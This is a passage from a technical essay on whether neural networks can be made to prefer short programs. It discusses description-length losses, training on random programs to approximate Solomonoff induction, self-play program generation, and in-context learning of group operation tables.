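If the number of cells needed grew as n log n, it would grow much more slowly. For 211 symbols, it would be about 1,130 cells, or 2.5 per cent of the table, whereas the networks needed 20 per cent. Huh's larger experiments cover only 97 to 120 symbols, too narrow a range to tell whether the number of cells HyperCube needs grows that slowly.

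## Can a network be trained to prefer short programs?

HyperCube's penalty helps little with tables whose rules are short but not group-like, such as x³ + xy² + y. A preference for short programs would cover both these tables and those of groups. Researchers have tried to give standard networks this preference either by adding the length of the network's description to the loss or by training on the output of random programs.

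### Description length as the loss

To apply MDL to a network, we need a code for its weights, and the choice of code decides which networks count as simple. Shaw and colleagues look for a code in which every function with a short program has a transformer with a short description. Since a transformer without loops can carry out only a fixed number of steps, they consider a family of ever larger ones. Let K_R(f) be the version of K that counts only programs within a limit R on time and memory. The family's code is asymptotically optimal if, for every dataset and every R, the shortest total description has at most

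min over f of [K_R(f) + bits for the data given f] + c

bits, where the constant c depends on neither the dataset nor R. As R grows, K_R falls towards K, so the description comes within a constant of the shortest that any two-part code can give.

To prove that such a code exists, Shaw and colleagues build an interpreter inside a transformer. The ALTA compiler sets the weights so that successive layers carry out successive steps of a program. The program is stored in a row of trainable vectors placed before the input. The interpreter is the same for every program, so it adds only to c. If all layers share the same weights, a program that runs longer doesn't need a longer description.

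The length of the description depends heavily on where the program is stored. Storing it in the width of the inner layers, which Shaw and colleagues also consider, makes the description grow with the square of the program's length.

As with the invariance theorem, c could be larger than the difference between two completions of a small table. Shaw and colleagues also warn that the guarantee covers only the shortest description, which training may not find.

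Shaw and colleagues assign each weight a range of possible values, described by bell curves, instead of a single value, so that training has a smooth objective to minimise. Another set of bell curves, shared by many weights, serves as the prior. A weight takes more bits to encode the further its range departs from the prior, so a weight whose value doesn't matter can keep the prior's range and take no bits. The loss is the total number of bits needed to encode the weights and the training answers. They prove that this objective, called a variational code, can also be asymptotically optimal.

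Training adjusts the prior as well. If half the weights in a group are close to 0 and half are close to 1, the prior can put a narrow bell curve at each value, and each weight then takes about 1 bit to encode. Weight decay corresponds to a single bell curve centred on zero, which can't favour such clusters.

### A short description that training doesn't find

Shaw and colleagues tested the objective on parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s). They trained transformers from random weights and built a solution by hand using ALTA. Every network got all its training examples right, so the test was whether it could handle longer strings.

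| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training answers | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

The objective strongly favours the right solution, whose description is about 3,000 times shorter than that of the solution training found, so the failure lies in the search. If a network for the modulo-97 table took 2.8 million bits to describe, listing all the cells would be far shorter, at 62,100 bits.

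To find out what went wrong, Shaw and colleagues trained a two-layer network that only had to reproduce its input. The prior for the hand-made solution had several narrow peaks, but the trained network's prior collapsed into a single peak, so training had lost the clusters that make a short description possible. The researchers suggest looking for optimisers that prevent this collapse, or for a different code.

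### Learning to predict random programs

Another approach changes the training data instead of the loss. Suppose a network sees many sequences that begin 0, 1, 0, 1, and 90 per cent of them continue with 0. Its loss is lowest if it gives 0 a probability of 90 per cent. If programs drawn from the universal prior produced the sequences, Solomonoff induction would also give 0 a probability of 90 per cent. A network that learned all such frequencies would therefore make the same predictions as Solomonoff induction without searching through programs.

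*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) proves that the frequencies converge to the universal prior as the amount of data and the limits on the programs grow. In their experiments, the researchers used a minimal language with seven instructions. Each program could run for 1,000 steps, use 200 memory cells and print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. They trained several types of network on 64 million sequences, in 500,000 batches of 128.

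These limits exclude the modulo-97 table, which has 9,409 cells and 97 symbols. A 16 × 16 table would just fit, but the program would have only about four steps per cell, and in this language even adding two numbers takes a loop.

Nobody can calculate Solomonoff induction's exact loss on these sequences, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper limit on it. For each sequence, they took the program that generated it, removed redundant instructions and used the length of what remained as the limit. Every type of network had a lower loss than this limit, and larger networks did better. The networks also had higher losses on sequences from longer programs, as Solomonoff induction would. But the limit is loose because it counts only one program, which may not be the shortest, and ignores the others that produce the same sequence, so a loss below it doesn't show that a network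 is close to Solomonoff induction.

In a narrower experiment, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on sequences of bits in which the last few bits determine the probability of the next one. For these sequences, a known algorithm exactly computes the ideal vote over all the rules considered, and the largest transformer matched it on sequences of the training length. Networks can therefore learn such a vote when the set of rules is limited. There is weaker evidence that networks learn something more general from random programs. On 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string, transformers trained on random programs were only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

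A network whose average loss is close to the ideal can still make large errors on a particular rule. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a network whose average loss exceeds the ideal by at most η. For infinitely many sources of data, the network's error can be of the order of η × 2^K, where K is the complexity of the source. Random sampling produces such a source with a probability of only about 2^(−K), so even large errors on it barely affect the average loss. If addition modulo 97 takes a 200-bit program, 2^K is about 10⁶⁰, so a low average loss guarantees nothing about the network's error on that rule.

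### Choosing which programs to learn from

Most short random programs print something trivial. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that a different way of sampling produced 137 times as many interesting programs. They also proved that, under mild conditions, changing the sampling probabilities gives the universal prior of another reference machine, so an experimenter who adjusts the sampling is choosing the language in which simplicity is measured.

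*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) leaves this choice to a second network, the generator. The generator writes programs, and the learner predicts their output one byte (a number from 0 to 255) at a time. Both start from random weights. The generator gets a high reward for a program if training on its output would move the learner's weights along the same line as their recent changes. A reward for output that is hard to predict would have encouraged the generator to print random bytes. The generator starts close to the universal prior and is penalized for moving away from it. As in the earlier study, each program has limited steps and memory.

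Within 512 rounds, the generator had produced programs for geometric, quadratic, cubic and Fibonacci-like sequences, all modulo 256. Cowsik and colleagues also drew 164 million programs from the fixed prior and found arithmetic sequences but none of these four kinds.

Cowsik and colleagues tested the learner on text, images, sound and other data that neither network had trained on. Its predictions improved steadily with more computation, while progress with the fixed prior was much slower. The researchers did not measure how close the learner came to Solomonoff induction, and all the models had fewer than 25 million parameters.

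One test resembles completing a table with 65,025 cells. The learner's input contains pairs of bytes, each followed by its sum modulo 256, and then a new pair without an answer. The weights don't change during the test, so the learner has to work out the rule from its input, which is known as in-context learning. After about four examples, it began to add the last four binary digits correctly, and by about eight examples the first four as well.

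Eight answers contain only 64 bits of information, which can be enough here because the bytes keep their usual meaning. The programming language has an instruction that adds 1 to a byte, so the order of the numbers is built into the training data. If arbitrary symbols replaced the bytes, specifying which symbol stands for which byte would alone take about 1,680 bits, and the learner would need at least 210 answers. Learners trained on the fixed prior showed little sign of in-context learning, although they had access to the same programs.

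### Unfamiliar tables in the input

Two other studies put part of an operation table into a network's input. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on some of the 841 operations of the form ax + by modulo 29 and hid some cells in every table. Each input contained up to 32 examples from one table but not the values of a and b.

Six-layer transformers trained on at least 256 operations could also fill in cells for operations they had never seen, including cells hidden throughout training. Those trained on fewer could do so only for familiar operations. He and colleagues suggest that these networks matched the examples to a memorised operation, while networks trained on many operations had to work out a and b from the input. With exactly 256 operations, the ability to handle new operations appeared and then faded as training continued.

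The numbers again keep their meaning, so two suitable examples are enough to determine a and b. The operations also have descriptions of almost equal length, since each needs only two numbers from 0 to 28. The experiment therefore can't show whether the network would prefer a simpler operation.

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (*In-Context Algebra*, 2025) trained a four-layer transformer on groups with 3 to 10 elements, and gave the elements new symbols in every sequence so that no symbol had a fixed meaning. A sequence contained up to 200 equations and could mix several groups, each with its own symbols. By the end of a long sequence, the network could answer about 90 per cent of questions by copying an earlier equation. In a harder test, they removed the equation in question and its reverse (b∘a for a∘b). With enough equations, the network still reached nearly perfect accuracy, including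 on groups of eight elements that were absent from training.

Todd and colleagues identified several strategies and tested each on sequences designed for it.

| Strategy | How it finds a∘b | Accuracy with 50 equations |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Repeats an earlier answer for a∘b | 100% |
| Commutative copying | Uses the answer for b∘a | 98% |
| Identity | If an earlier equation shows that a is the identity, answers b | 99% |
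| Cancellation | Rules out answers already used in row a or column b | 97% |
| Associativity | Combines several equations by moving the brackets | 60.2% |

They also wrote programs for these strategies and applied them in turn to sequences where copying was impossible. On average across sequences of different lengths, the programs solved 84.7 per cent of the questions and the network solved 87.3 per cent. To check that the network uses these strategies, they altered its input and its internal activations. When they inserted an equation that falsely made one symbol the identity, for example, a component of the network lowered that symbol's score as an answer.

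A network trained on one fixed table can learn a position around a circle for each symbol. The network here works without such positions because a symbol's role changes with every sequence. These changes also seem to make general rules more useful. This network treats the identity as special, whereas Kvinge and colleagues found no sign that networks trained on a fixed table do so.

### Do these strategies choose the simplest operation?

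We can apply the strategies to the five-letter puzzle. Commutative copying fills two of the eight hidden cells, k∘d and k∘w. The visible entries show that r is the identity, which fills three more. Cancellation alone leaves two possible letters for each of the last three cells, but associativity settles them. For example, w is d∘m, so

d∘w = d∘(d∘m) = (d∘d)∘m = k∘m = r.

The same method gives the other two. All eight answers agree with addition, even though the procedure never compares program lengths. The strategies exclude the rival because it lacks the regularities they depend on. A network with the accuracies in the table would probably fill in the first five cells and have more trouble with the last three.

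These assumptions could come entirely from the training data, which contained only groups. The network did well on semigroups, which are associative but need not have an identity or inverses. It did worse on quasigroups, which have Latin squares as tables but need not be associative, and its performance collapsed on magmas, which can have any table. Any learner must fail on arbitrary tables, by the counting argument. The weaker results on quasigroups suggest that the network relies on properties of groups, not just on the absence of repeats in rows and columns.

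A habit learned from groups can also lead to a wrong answer. The component that copies answers supports whichever answer it finds, right or wrong, so it can use b∘a for a∘b in a group where the order matters.

Todd and colleagues did not test whether the network chooses the simplest operation that fits. Such a test would need entries that fit two operations, with the one that takes a longer program more common in the training data. A network that followed the training frequencies would choose that operation, so choosing the shorter one would be evidence of a preference it had not learned from the data.

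### What the training data leave open

Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the No Free Lunch argument also applies to training on random programs. A network could fit every training sequence and still behave arbitrarily on sequences outside the training set.

The set-up of Grau-Moya and colleagues allows about 10³¹⁵ different sequences of 256 symbols, and training covered at most 64 million of them. We can think of the predictor as a table with a row for every possible beginning of a sequence, where each row gives the probabilities for the next symbol. The training data cover only a tiny part of that table, so something other than the data has to explain why the network fills in the rest sensibly.

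The convergence proof by Grau-Moya and colleagues assumes unlimited data and a network that can learn the right frequencies. They accept that inductive bias matters when data are limited, and suggest that the tendency of untrained networks to produce simple functions helps in practice. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend investigating how far successful networks have a bias toward simple functions before they see any data.

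The experiments suggest that both the data and the network matter. Cowsik and colleagues changed only how they chose the training programs. On an arithmetic test set, small learners had a loss of 7.94 bits per byte after training on uniformly random programs, hardly better than the 8 bits for guessing, but only 0.22 after training with the generator. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead trained different types of network on the same data. On sequences four times as long as those in training, transformers failed, while LSTMs (an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory) still predicted well. This difference must come from the networks or the way they learn.
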